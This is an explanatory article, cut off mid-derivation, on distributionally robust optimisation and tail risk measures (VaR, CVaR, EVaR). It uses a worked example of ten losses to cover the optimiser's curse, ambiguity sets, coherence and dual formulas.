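# Distributionally robust risk and CVaR bounds for learned decisions

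## What problem do robust risk bounds address?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of plausible probability distributions, finds the highest average loss each decision could have under any of them, and chooses the decision for which this is lowest. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Both replace the expected loss with a larger number, which under the right conditions is an upper bound on the average loss a decision will go on to incur.

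### From data to a decision

Take a baker who must choose tonight how many loaves to bake for tomorrow. Write x for the decision, Z for the uncertain outcome (here, demand) and ℓ(x, Z) for the loss, the number that the decision costs once the outcome is in. Higher is always worse. The outcome comes from a true distribution P*. A baker who knew P* and cared only about the average would solve

minimise over x: E_P*[ ℓ(x, Z) ]

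*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces this problem, the stochastic program, to independent work by Beale and Dantzig in 1955. The stochastic program is also the theoretical basis of empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to train a machine-learning model. Planning with a whole distribution already improves on planning with a point forecast. If demand is 0 or 100 loaves with equal odds and the baker plans for the mean of 50, every day ends 50 loaves over or 50 short, although the plan on paper shows no loss. Kuhn and colleagues use the usual name for this error, the "flaw of averages".

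In practice the baker doesn't know P* and has only n past outcomes. The simplest estimate of P* is the empirical distribution, which gives each outcome weight 1/n. Using it in place of P* means minimising the average loss over the data. Alternatively, the baker can fit a parametric family, such as the normal distributions, and use the fitted member. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the family may not contain P* and that a small sample can give a poor estimate of the parameter. Whichever estimate the baker chooses is called the nominal distribution, and the baker then optimises as though it were the true one.

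### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the decision with the lowest estimated loss can introduce a bias that the individual estimates don't have. Suppose two decisions each have a loss of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so each has a true average loss of 1. A learner observes one independent outcome for each and picks the decision with the lower observed loss. At least one of the observations is 0 with probability 3/4, so the chosen decision's observed loss averages 0.5, even though its true average loss is still 1.

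*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. Its simplest example has three options of equal true value, each estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This bias grows to about 1.5 with ten equal options and about 2 with thirty, so searching more options makes the highest estimate less trustworthy.

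Real differences between the options weaken the curse. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced the original article's disappointment figures after a reader found an error in the simulation. The original article gave an expected disappointment of only 0.22 for a spacing of 1.0.

| Spacing between the true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
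|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the spacing is zero, all three options are equally good, so the choice does no harm, but the forecast is still wrong. A sensible decision can therefore come with a misleading forecast, and an upper bound on risk serves mainly to correct it.

For decisions based on a sample average, the direction of the error follows from a short argument. The average loss of any one fixed decision over the data is an unbiased estimate of its true average loss. The minimum over all decisions is never above the value for any one of them, so in expectation the estimated optimum lies at or below the true optimum. The true risk of the chosen decision, meanwhile, cannot be lower than the true optimum. Hence:

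expected estimated optimum ≤ true optimum ≤ true risk of the chosen decision

More data narrow the gap, but they do not make disappointment rare. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes the point that the probability of a true loss above the predicted one does not vanish as the sample grows. A fixed decision shows why: its sample average falls below its true mean about half the time at any large sample size, and selection only tilts the odds further. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) takes this probability as its definition of "out-of-sample disappointment" and requires a good method to drive it down exponentially fast in the number of observations. The plain sample average fails that requirement. (Smith and Winkler's disappointment is an average amount, so the two uses of the word measure different things.)

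Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which discounts every estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. If true values scatter around zero with standard deviation 1 and the estimation error also has standard deviation 1, each estimate should be halved, and the chosen option's true value then equals its discounted estimate on average. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), its author's own article, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, overlapped heavily with theirs and also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help to set the discount.

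How well this remedy works depends on the prior beliefs and the model behind it. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, describe the same over-optimism in decisions that minimise expected loss under a Bayesian model, for example when a small sample is combined with an overconfident prior. Their account is compatible with Smith and Winkler's, because discounting works on average when the prior is right and Dellaporta and colleagues are concerned with cases where it is wrong.

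### Ten losses and three sources of trouble

A small example helps to keep the different kinds of uncertainty apart. Some fixed decision leads to one of ten equally likely losses:

0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 10

The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 3.07.

Even a decision-maker who knows this list exactly faces a loss of 7 or 10 one time in five. This risk comes from randomness under a known distribution, so more data will not reduce it. The decision-maker can only choose a decision whose large losses are smaller or less likely.

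Now suppose that the list is unknown and the learner has five independent draws from it. With probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, none of the five is a 7 or a 10. The largest loss in the data is then at most 4, and the empirical distribution leaves out the severe outcomes. More data fixes this problem. Economists since Keynes and Knight, both writing in 1921, have distinguished unknown probabilities, usually called ambiguity, from ordinary risk. Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO with Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on an urn whose mix they don't know. Many prefer the known urn even when the other offers odds that are as good or better.

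The distribution can also change after training. If one of the two zeros in the list becomes a second 10, the mean rises from 3 to 4. A learner with a million draws from the old list will estimate the mean very precisely as 3.00, which is now too low by 1. More draws from the old list won't correct this, because the estimate converges to the old mean instead of the mean under P*, the distribution the decision will actually face.

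Randomness, estimation error and distribution shift require different protection, though the formulas can look identical. A tail measure such as CVaR addresses randomness. Estimation error requires a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Distribution shift requires a margin as large as the shift one wants to guard against, however large the training sample was. A guarantee that assumes independent draws from P* therefore offers no protection against a shift, which is easy to overlook when the same robust objective is used for both estimation error and shift.

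### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The tail fraction α is the share of worst outcomes under consideration. Value-at-risk (VaR) at α is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. For the ten losses at α = 0.2, VaR is 4, because exactly two losses exceed 4. CVaR at α is the mean loss over the worst α share of outcomes, here (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5.

VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure the losses beyond that point. If the 10 were 100, the VaR would still be 4, while the CVaR would jump to 53.5. VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) give this defect as one reason to prefer CVaR. Another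 is that VaR is difficult to minimise and can have many local minima when it is computed from scenarios.

Their main contribution was a formula. For a random loss L,

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[ max(L − t, 0) ] }

The number t is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average excess over it, scaled up by 1/α. With the ten losses and t = 4, the excesses are 3 and 6, the average excess is 0.9, and the total is 4 + 0.9/0.2 = 8.5. At t = 3 the total is 9 and at t = 10 it is 10. Every t from 4 to 7 gives the minimum of 8.5, and the left end of that interval is the VaR. Nobody has to find the VaR first, then; it falls out of the calculation. When the loss is convex in x, the expression is convex in x and t together, so a single convex minimisation finds the decision and its threshold at once. (Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for 1 − α, so their β = 0.95 is α = 0.05 here.)

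The 1999 manuscript assumes a loss distribution without jumps, but the distribution of a list of ten numbers consists entirely of jumps. Taking the mean of all losses at or above the VaR would give (4 + 7 + 10)/3 = 7, which covers three tenths of the outcomes instead of two. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the treatment to distributions with jumps, which matter in practice because most applied models use scenarios or finite samples. CVaR is then the mean over exactly the worst share α of the outcomes, splitting an outcome where necessary. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter consists of the 10, the 7 and half of the 4, so the CVaR is (10 + 7 + 2)/2.5 = 7.6.

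For normally distributed losses, CVaR adds little to the mean and standard deviation, because it equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising VaR, CVaR or variance then gives the same portfolio, if α is at most one half and the required return is a binding constraint. When losses are skewed, the mean and standard deviation no longer determine CVaR. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the ten losses has a CVaR of about 7.3 at α = 0.2, while the actual CVaR is 8.5.

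### Ambiguity sets and the robust decision

An ambiguity set 𝒫 is a collection of distributions that the decision-maker is not prepared to rule out. Many such sets contain everything within some distance of the nominal distribution, and the greatest distance allowed is the radius r. The DRO problem is

minimise over x: the largest value of E_P[ ℓ(x, Z) ] over all P in 𝒫

As a crude example, let 𝒫 contain every distribution reachable by moving at most 0.1 of probability among the ten losses. Moving 0.1 from a loss of 0 to the loss of 10 produces the worst distribution in 𝒫, so the worst-case mean is 4. This set includes the change after training described above.

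Kuhn and colleagues place DRO between two older approaches. Stochastic programming uses one distribution, which gives 3 for the ten losses. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, ignores probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set, which gives 10 however unlikely that outcome is. Kuhn and colleagues argue that this can be far too cautious. Changing the radius r moves DRO between these extremes, and at r = 0 only the nominal distribution remains. CVaR belongs to the same family, since by duality it equals a worst-case mean over a particular ambiguity set.

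If P* lies in 𝒫, the worst-case (largest) mean over 𝒫 is an upper bound on the mean under P*. This holds for every decision simultaneously, so it holds for whichever one the optimiser selects, despite the selection effect behind the curse. The argument gives no guarantee if P* lies outside 𝒫.

That condition often fails in practice. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) reports experiments on the newsvendor problem, which is the textbook name for the baker's problem. The robust models still showed positive disappointment on average, meaning that out-of-sample costs exceeded the optimised worst case. The paper describes this as typical of DRO, though DRO still does better than ordinary stochastic programming. An ambiguity set that varies with the decision reduced the disappointment but required more computation. If actual costs exceed the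 worst case on average, the ambiguity sets cannot have reliably contained the true distribution, so a reader can conclude very little from a method being called "robust" without knowing how its set was chosen.

### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Bayesian methods describe uncertainty about a distribution by assigning probabilities to its possible parameter values. The prior is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that parameter value, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The posterior predictive is the distribution of the next outcome, averaged over the posterior.

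The learner whose five draws included no 7 and no 10 doesn't know the probability p of such a severe loss, which is actually 0.2. The empirical estimate of p is zero. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the posterior density is 6(1 − p)⁵, and the posterior predictive probability that the next loss is severe is 1/7, or about 0.14. This is much closer to the truth than zero, but still too low. The posterior also assigns a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, to p being above 0.2, which the single figure of 0.14 doesn't show.

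A decision-maker who minimises the average loss under the posterior predictive uses only the 0.14. A more cautious decision-maker can apply CVaR to the spread of the posterior, or build an ambiguity set from the posterior, as Dellaporta and colleagues do.

### Origins

Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the first distributionally robust model, a 1958 newsvendor problem in which the planner knows only the mean and variance of demand. For decades afterwards, most work used such moment sets, which fix a few averages and leave the rest of the distribution open. In finance, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. One is that a combined position should never count as riskier than the sum of its parts, which VaR violates. Under a mild technical condition, the measures with all four properties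 are exactly the worst-case expectations over sets of distributions, which connects the finance literature to Scarf's work. The manuscript that introduced the CVaR formula is dated September 1999, and the *Journal of Risk* published it as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Modern DRO took shape over the following decade, and Delage and Ye's moment-based treatment of 2010 was one of its landmarks. Moment sets have a weakness when data are plentiful, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues replaced them with neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, typically the empirical one. The early versions required a finite list of possible outcomes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, among others, removed that restriction around 2018 with sets based on the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance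 that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

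## Why is CVaR a worst case over distributions?

For the ten losses at α = 0.2, CVaR is 8.5, the average of 7 and 10. It is also the highest mean we can get by reweighting the nominal distribution, which puts probability 0.1 on each loss, without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α = 5. The reweighting that achieves this puts 0.5 on the 7 and 0.5 on the 10. The two calculations agree for every α and every loss distribution with a finite mean, so minimising CVaR is a DRO problem whose ambiguity set consists of these reweightings. The proof starts from the minimum formula and is easier to follow once we know where that minimum lies.

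### Why the best threshold is the VaR

The CVaR formula takes the minimum, over all thresholds t, of the expression

F(t) = t + (1/α) · E[ max(L − t, 0) ]

One can think of t as a reserve bought in advance at a price of 1 per unit. Any loss beyond the reserve costs 1/α per unit, which is 5 when α = 0.2. An extra unit of reserve then costs 1 and saves 5 whenever the loss exceeds the reserve, so it is worth buying as long as that happens more than a fifth of the time. The best reserve is therefore the VaR, where the probability of a larger loss has fallen to α.

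More exactly, the slope of F just to the right of t is 1 − P(L > t)/α, and just to the left it is 1 − P(L ≥ t)/α. Because F is convex, t is a minimiser exactly when the left slope is at most zero and the right slope is at least zero:

P(L > t) ≤ α ≤ P(L ≥ t)

The smallest t that satisfies this is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved this in their 2002 paper for any loss with a finite mean, even if its distribution has jumps. For the ten losses, the slope is −0.5 between 3 and 4, zero between 4 and 7, and 0.5 between 7 and 10.

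Papers can define VaR as different points on the flat stretch. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) studies planning for agents that observe their surroundings only partially. It defines VaR as the upper end of the stretch, which is 7 for the ten losses instead of 4. The CVaR is the same under both definitions.

VaR is therefore the point where the minimum is reached, and CVaR is the minimum value. Rockafellar and Uryasev see this as the fundamental reason CVaR is easier to work with. A small change to an optimisation problem can move the minimiser a long way while barely changing the minimum value. For example, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.199 raises the VaR of the ten losses from 4 to 7, but the CVaR only from 8.50 to 8.51.

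The formula also works inside constraints. A designer can require a CVaR of at most 20 over the worst 1% and at most 8 over the worst 10%, and give each limit its own t. With a finite list of scenarios, one extra variable for each scenario under each limit replaces the maximum in F. The problem is then a linear program if the objective, the loss and the other constraints are linear in the decision.

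### Deriving the worst case

Let P be the nominal distribution and Q a reweighting of it. The density w of Q relative to P is the factor by which Q multiplies the probability of each outcome, so E_Q[L] = E_P[w · L]. The dual form of CVaR is:

CVaR_α(L) = the largest E_Q[L] over all Q with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α

To see why, take any such Q and any threshold t. Then

E_Q[L] = t + E_Q[L − t]
≤ t + E_Q[ max(L − t, 0) ]
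= t + E_P[ w · max(L − t, 0) ]
≤ t + (1/α) · E_P[ max(L − t, 0) ] = F(t)

The first inequality replaces negative values of L − t with zero, and the second uses the cap on w. The bound holds for every t, so E_Q[L] is at most the minimum of F, which is the CVaR.

To reach this limit, we can choose a Q that multiplies the probability of every outcome above the VaR by 1/α and of every outcome below it by 0. The outcomes above the VaR have total probability at most α under P, so they have at most 1 under Q. Outcomes exactly at the VaR get the remaining probability, which requires a factor of at most 1/α because P(L ≥ VaR) is at least α. With t equal to the VaR, both inequalities become equalities.

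At α = 0.25 the cap on the density is 4, so no single loss can have a probability above 0.4. The worst distribution puts 0.4 on the 10, 0.4 on the 7 and the remaining 0.2 on the 4, because the worst quarter includes only half of the 4's nominal probability. Its mean is 7.6, as before. At α = 1 the cap is 1, so only the nominal distribution is allowed, and its mean is 3. At α = 0.1 or below, all the probability can go to the largest loss, and CVaR is 10.

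The dual shows that the nominal CVaR is an upper bound on the true average loss if the true distribution has a density of at most 1/α relative to the nominal one. In the earlier example of a change after training, a zero becomes a second 10. The probability of a 10 doubles and no other probability rises, so the new distribution has a density of at most 2 relative to the old one. The CVaR of the old list at α = 0.5 is 5.2, which is an upper bound on the new mean of 4.

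However, reweighting cannot introduce new outcomes. The learner whose five draws contain nothing above 4 will compute a CVaR of at most 4, no matter how small α is, although the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 8.5. Wasserstein sets can also move probability to outcomes that are not in the data.

### Coherence

Maximising over distributions is also what makes a risk measure behave sensibly when losses are combined. Artzner and colleagues' four axioms, restated for a risk measure ρ that takes losses, are:

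- **Monotonicity:** if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
- **Translation:** adding a certain loss c raises the risk by c, so ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(kL) = k · ρ(L) for every k ≥ 0.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

Any worst-case mean ρ over a fixed set of distributions satisfies all four properties. The first three hold for the mean under each distribution, and taking the maximum preserves them. For subadditivity, the distribution that is worst for L₁ + L₂ gives L₁ a mean of at most ρ(L₁) and L₂ a mean of at most ρ(L₂), so ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

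The converse is the general theorem mentioned earlier, that every coherent risk measure is the supremum (the least upper bound) of expected losses over some set of distributions. Ang, Sun and Yao describe this as a classical result in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, and they call the set the risk envelope. With finitely many outcomes, homogeneity and subadditivity together make ρ a maximum of linear functions, each a weighted sum of the losses. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and the translation axiom makes the weights add up to 1, so the weights are probabilities. With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem also needs a mild continuity condition.

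Choosing a coherent risk measure is therefore the same act as choosing an ambiguity set. Some examples for the ten losses at α = 0.2:

| Risk measure | Ambiguity set | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The nominal distribution alone | 3 |
| Half the mean plus half the CVaR | Densities between 0.5 and 3 | 5.75 |
| CVaR | Densities of at most 5 | 8.5 |
| Largest loss | Every reweighting | 10 |

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, objects to relying on either the average or the worst case, particularly in constraints. A requirement that holds only on average may suit long-running operations whose ups and downs cancel, but he finds it absurd for keeping a building safe or avoiding bankruptcy. Guarding against every conceivable storm or earthquake can leave no feasible design.

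VaR has no row in the table because it isn't coherent. It violates subadditivity for the two loans introduced earlier, since the pair has a VaR of 100 and each loan alone has a VaR of 0. CVaR satisfies subadditivity in this case. At α = 0.05, each loan has a CVaR of 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. Both loans fail with probability 0.16%, so the worst 5% for the pair consists of that 0.16% and another 4.84% in which one loan fails. The pair's CVaR is therefore (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, which is less than the sum of the separate CVaRs, 160.

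*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) warns that most definitions of the tail mean agree for continuous losses, but a careless definition can be incoherent when the distribution has jumps. For example, averaging all losses at or above the VaR gives 4 for each loan and about 102 for the pair, which violates subadditivity almost as badly as VaR does.

Averaging only the losses strictly above the VaR also fails, because increasing a loss can lower the average, which violates monotonicity. For the ten losses at α = 0.55, the VaR is 2 and the losses above it average 6. If one of the 2s rises to 2.5, the VaR stays at 2, but the average now includes the 2.5 and falls to 5.3. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that splitting the outcome at the VaR avoids both problems, and that the resulting CVaR is coherent for every loss distribution.

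Rockafellar also rejects the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, a common safety margin, as incoherent. For example, a decision might pay out 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise cost nothing. Its mean loss is −1 and its standard deviation is 3, so with a multiple of 1 its risk is 2. Doing nothing has a risk of 0, so by this measure it is less risky than a free chance of a gain.

The axioms are also debatable. Homogeneity is doubtful for a very large investment, because selling it may depress the price, so a position ten times the size can be more than ten times as risky. Convex risk measures replace homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker requirement of convexity. They also take a worst case over distributions, but they subtract a penalty from the expected loss under each one, so implausible distributions count for less without being excluded. For many purposes convexity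 is the property that matters, because it keeps the optimisation tractable. Pariente and Indelman give this as one reason for using a coherent measure in planning, and they criticise an earlier planning method based on VaR for its lack of coherence.

### Subpopulations and limits on VaR

Suppose a group makes up a share g of the population, with g ≥ α. Restricting attention to the group means multiplying the probability of each member by 1/g and that of everyone else by 0. Since 1/g ≤ 1/α, the group's distribution lies in the ambiguity set of CVaR, and so

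mean loss in the group ≤ CVaR_α(L)

This holds for every group of at least that size at once, and nobody has to name the groups or record who belongs to them. If the ten losses belong to ten equally common types of user, any two types together average at most 8.5. The type with the loss of 10 exceeds that bound on its own because it makes up only a tenth of the population. The bound also holds when the mix of users changes. If later users all come from one group that made up 20% of the original population, their average loss is still at most 8.5, provided that losses within the group haven't changed.

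CVaR can't distinguish a badly served group from bad luck. If two equally large groups of users each face the same ten equally likely losses, both groups can have a mean loss of 3 while the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 8.5, because the worst fifth consists of unlucky members of both groups. A high CVaR therefore does not show that any identifiable group does badly, although a low CVaR does guarantee that every large enough group does well on average.

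The second consequence concerns limits on probability. CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the losses strictly above it, so it is never below the VaR. (At α = 0.25 the weights for the ten losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 7.6.) Hence

if CVaR_α(L) ≤ c, then VaR_α(L) ≤ c, and P(L > c) ≤ α

Rockafellar and Uryasev stressed from the start that portfolios with a low CVaR must also have a low VaR. This helps with limits on the probability of a violation, known as chance constraints, which are hard to optimise directly. Rockafellar notes that they are often not convex, or even continuous, in the decision, and that they treat a slight violation and a disaster alike. Replacing such a limit with a limit on CVaR gives a convex constraint whenever the loss is convex in the decision, and any decision that meets the CVaR limit also meets the original one.

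A decision that meets the limit on CVaR also meets the same limit on VaR, but the reverse need not hold. With c = 5 and α = 0.2, the ten losses have a VaR of 4, which is within the limit, but their CVaR exceeds it by a wide margin. A planner who cares only about how often a loss exceeds 5 would therefore reject an acceptable decision by using the CVaR limit.

### Entropic value-at-risk

The cap on the density is a strict condition, because a single outcome whose probability rises by more than 1/α takes a distribution outside the set. A softer condition limits the average of the log density. The KL divergence of Q from P is

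KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln w ]

and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) in 2011. It is the worst-case mean over a KL ball, the set of all distributions within a given KL divergence of the nominal one:

EVaR_α(L) = the largest E_Q[L] over all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/α)

With this radius, the comparison with CVaR takes one line. If w ≤ 1/α everywhere, then E_Q[ln w] ≤ ln(1/α), so every distribution in the CVaR set is also in the KL ball, and the maximum over the larger set cannot be smaller. Together with the previous result this gives the chain

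VaR_α(L) ≤ CVaR_α(L) ≤ EVaR_α(L) ≤ largest possible loss

To compute EVaR, one uses an equivalent formula with a single variable s:

EVaR_α(L) = min over s > 0 of (1/s) · ln( E[e^{sL}] / α )

The same expression comes from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large loss by P(L ≥ a) ≤ e^{−sa} · E[e^{sL}]. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for a gives the expression inside the minimum. EVaR is thus the lowest threshold a for which Chernoff's inequality can guarantee that P(L ≥ a) is at most α.

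For the ten losses at α = 0.2, the minimum is near s = 0.61 and EVaR is about 9.20. The worst distribution in the ball multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to e^{sL}. It puts about 0.81 on the loss of 10, 0.13 on the loss of 7 and the remaining 0.06 on the other eight losses. The probability of the loss of 10 grows about eightfold, whereas the CVaR set allows at most a fivefold increase.

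| Loss distribution | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten losses, α = 0.2 | 4 | 8.5 | 9.20 |
| Standard normal, α = 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 2.45 |
| Standard normal, α = 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.03 |

The main reason to accept EVaR's extra caution is that it can be much easier to compute. For a sum of independent losses, E[e^{sL}] is the product of the separate expectations. With a hundred independent losses that take ten values each, evaluating this product for a given s takes about a thousand terms, whereas calculating the CVaR by listing every combination would take 10¹⁰⁰. But if L has a heavy upper tail, as a lognormal loss does, E[e^{sL}] is infinite for every positive s, so EVaR is infinite at every α below 1 even though the CVaR is finite.

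## How is the worst-case risk over an ambiguity set computed?

EVaR is the highest mean over a KL ball, which contains infinitely many distributions, but we can compute it by minimizing over one number, s. Similar simplifications work for most ambiguity sets in use.

### Replacing distributions with prices

Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a game in which a fictitious adversary, often called nature, picks the worst distribution after the decision-maker has chosen x. If the outcomes are continuous, nature must choose infinitely many probabilities. But the mean loss is linear in those probabilities, and there are only a few constraints on them. They must sum to one, and they must either stay within a set distance of the nominal distribution or be consistent with a few known averages.

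Duality puts a price on the constraint. Suppose that nature may leave the ball but pays λ for each unit of distance. A distribution inside the ball pays at most λr, so for every λ ≥ 0

worst-case mean ≤ λr + the largest value of { E_Q[L] − λ · distance(Q, P) } over all Q

The maximum on the right has no distance limit. For the usual distances, it either has a formula or splits into a separate small problem for each data point. Every λ gives a valid upper bound (weak duality), so a solver that stops early never underestimates the worst-case mean. The best λ gives the worst-case mean itself (strong duality). Kuhn and colleagues prove strong duality for divergence and Wasserstein sets whenever r > 0, under mild conditions on the loss and the distance.

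The decision-maker's problem also gets simpler, because a minimisation over x of a maximum over distributions becomes a single minimisation over x and λ. For the KL and Wasserstein sets below, this problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in x.

CVaR adds one more variable, because it is itself a minimum over a threshold t:

worst-case CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · worst-case mean of max(L − t, 0) }

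This formula swaps the order of the maximum over distributions and the minimum over t, which needs a proof. According to Kuhn and colleagues, many papers justify the swap with Sion's minimax theorem, but its conditions fail for many popular ambiguity sets and for every non-trivial convex loss on an unbounded space. Their proof instead uses the fact that the minimised expression grows without limit as t goes to plus or minus infinity. It requires only a convex ambiguity set and finite mean absolute losses, so the formula usually holds even when the conditions of Sion's theorem fail.

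### Divergence sets

For a KL ball the derivation takes three lines. Let Q_λ be the distribution that multiplies each nominal probability by e^{L/λ} and then rescales the results to sum to one. Its density is e^{L/λ}/M, where M = E_P[e^{L/λ}]. For any other Q,

KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[L]/λ + ln M

A KL divergence is never negative, so E_Q[L] ≤ λ · KL(Q‖P) + λ ln M. Inside the ball the first term is at most λr, which gives the KL dual:

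worst-case mean = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E_P[e^{L/λ}] }

The two sides are equal because some λ makes the divergence of Q_λ from P exactly r, and that Q_λ is the worst-case distribution. If r is large enough for all the probability to go to the largest loss, the worst-case mean is that loss. Setting s = 1/λ and r = ln(1/α) gives the formula for EVaR. The argument works for any nominal distribution, such as the empirical distribution, a fitted model or a posterior predictive.

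For the ten losses and r = 0.05, the best λ is about 10.7 and the worst-case mean is 4.02. The worst-case distribution tilts mildly towards large losses, putting probability 0.18 on the 10, 0.14 on the 7 and 0.07 on each zero, compared with 0.1 on each loss under the nominal distribution.

When r is small, λ is large, and a series expansion gives λ ln E_P[e^{L/λ}] ≈ mean + variance/(2λ). The dual is then a minimum of λr + variance/(2λ) plus the mean, and the best λ is the standard deviation divided by √(2r). Hence

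worst-case mean ≈ mean + √(2r) · standard deviation

| Radius r | Approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| 0.05 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| 0.5 | 6.07 | 6.46 |
| ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 8.50 | 9.20 |
| 3 | 10.51 | 10 |

At moderate radii the approximation is too low, because the ten losses have a long upper tail that the standard deviation does not reflect. The next term in the expansion is r times the third central moment, divided by three times the variance. At r = 0.05 this term is 0.06 and raises the estimate to 4.03. At r = 3 the approximation exceeds the largest loss, so it is no longer useful.

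For the χ² divergence, defined as half the mean of (w − 1)², the same expression is exact when r is small enough. Since the density w has mean 1, the mean loss rises by E_P[(w − 1)(L − mean)], which is at most the standard deviation of w times that of L. Inside the ball the standard deviation of w is at most √(2r), so the mean loss rises by at most √(2r) times the standard deviation of L. This bound is attained as long as no probability has to go below zero, which for the ten losses means r up to 0.52.

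*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) treats the term added to the mean as a measure of a decision's fragility. The paper defines worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case mean rises as the set begins to grow around the nominal distribution. For KL and other smooth divergences, this sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses, and the worst-case mean rises with √r. For total variation, which measures how much probability moves, the sensitivity is the range of the losses, and the rise is proportional to r. This is why moving 0.1 of probability among the ten losses, whose range is 10, raised the mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1.

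The choice of divergence can therefore change which decision looks better. Suppose a second decision has a loss of 8 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. Its mean loss is 3, the same as for the ten losses, but its standard deviation is larger (3.87 against 3.07) and its range is smaller (8 against 10). Over a KL ball with r = 0.05, the ten losses have the lower worst-case mean, at 4.02 against 4.25. Over a total variation ball that allows 0.1 of probability to move, the second decision has the lower worst-case mean, at 3.8 against 4.

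A worst-case CVaR can equal the largest possible loss even when the radius is small. Doubling the probability of the loss of 10 from 0.1 to 0.2, and scaling down the other probabilities, takes a KL divergence of only 0.044. The worst fifth of outcomes then consists entirely of tens. So at r = 0.05 the worst-case CVaR at α = 0.2 is 10, the largest loss, even though the worst-case mean has risen only from 3 to 4.02. The bound is this conservative because the tail measure and the ambiguity set both protect against the same large losses.

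### Moment sets

Suppose the decision-maker knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss and nothing else about its distribution. The worst CVaR follows from the argument just used for χ². By the dual form of CVaR, the density w is at most 1/α, so E[w²] ≤ (1/α) · E[w] = 1/α. The variance of w is then at most 1/α − 1, and

worst-case CVaR_α(L) = μ + σ · √((1 − α)/α)

At α = 0.2 the square root is 2, so the bound for the ten losses is 3 + 2 × 3.07 = 9.13, compared with their actual CVaR of 8.5. The distribution that attains this bound has the same mean and variance as the ten losses but only two possible losses, 9.13 with probability 0.2 and 1.47 with probability 0.8.

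The gap widens as α falls. At α = 0.05 the multiplier of σ is 4.36, compared with 2.06 for a normal distribution. For the ten losses the formula gives 16.4, well above the largest loss of 10, because the set includes distributions with losses that cannot occur. If an upper limit on the loss is known, adding it as a constraint on the set removes these distributions.

For other losses the dual has a geometric form. The method looks for a quadratic function of the outcome that lies on or above the loss everywhere and has the lowest possible mean. Every distribution in the set gives a quadratic the same mean, because the mean and variance determine it. That common value is therefore an upper bound for all of them. In the CVaR example, with t = 5.30, the quadratic is

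5.30 + 0.326 · (L − 1.47)²

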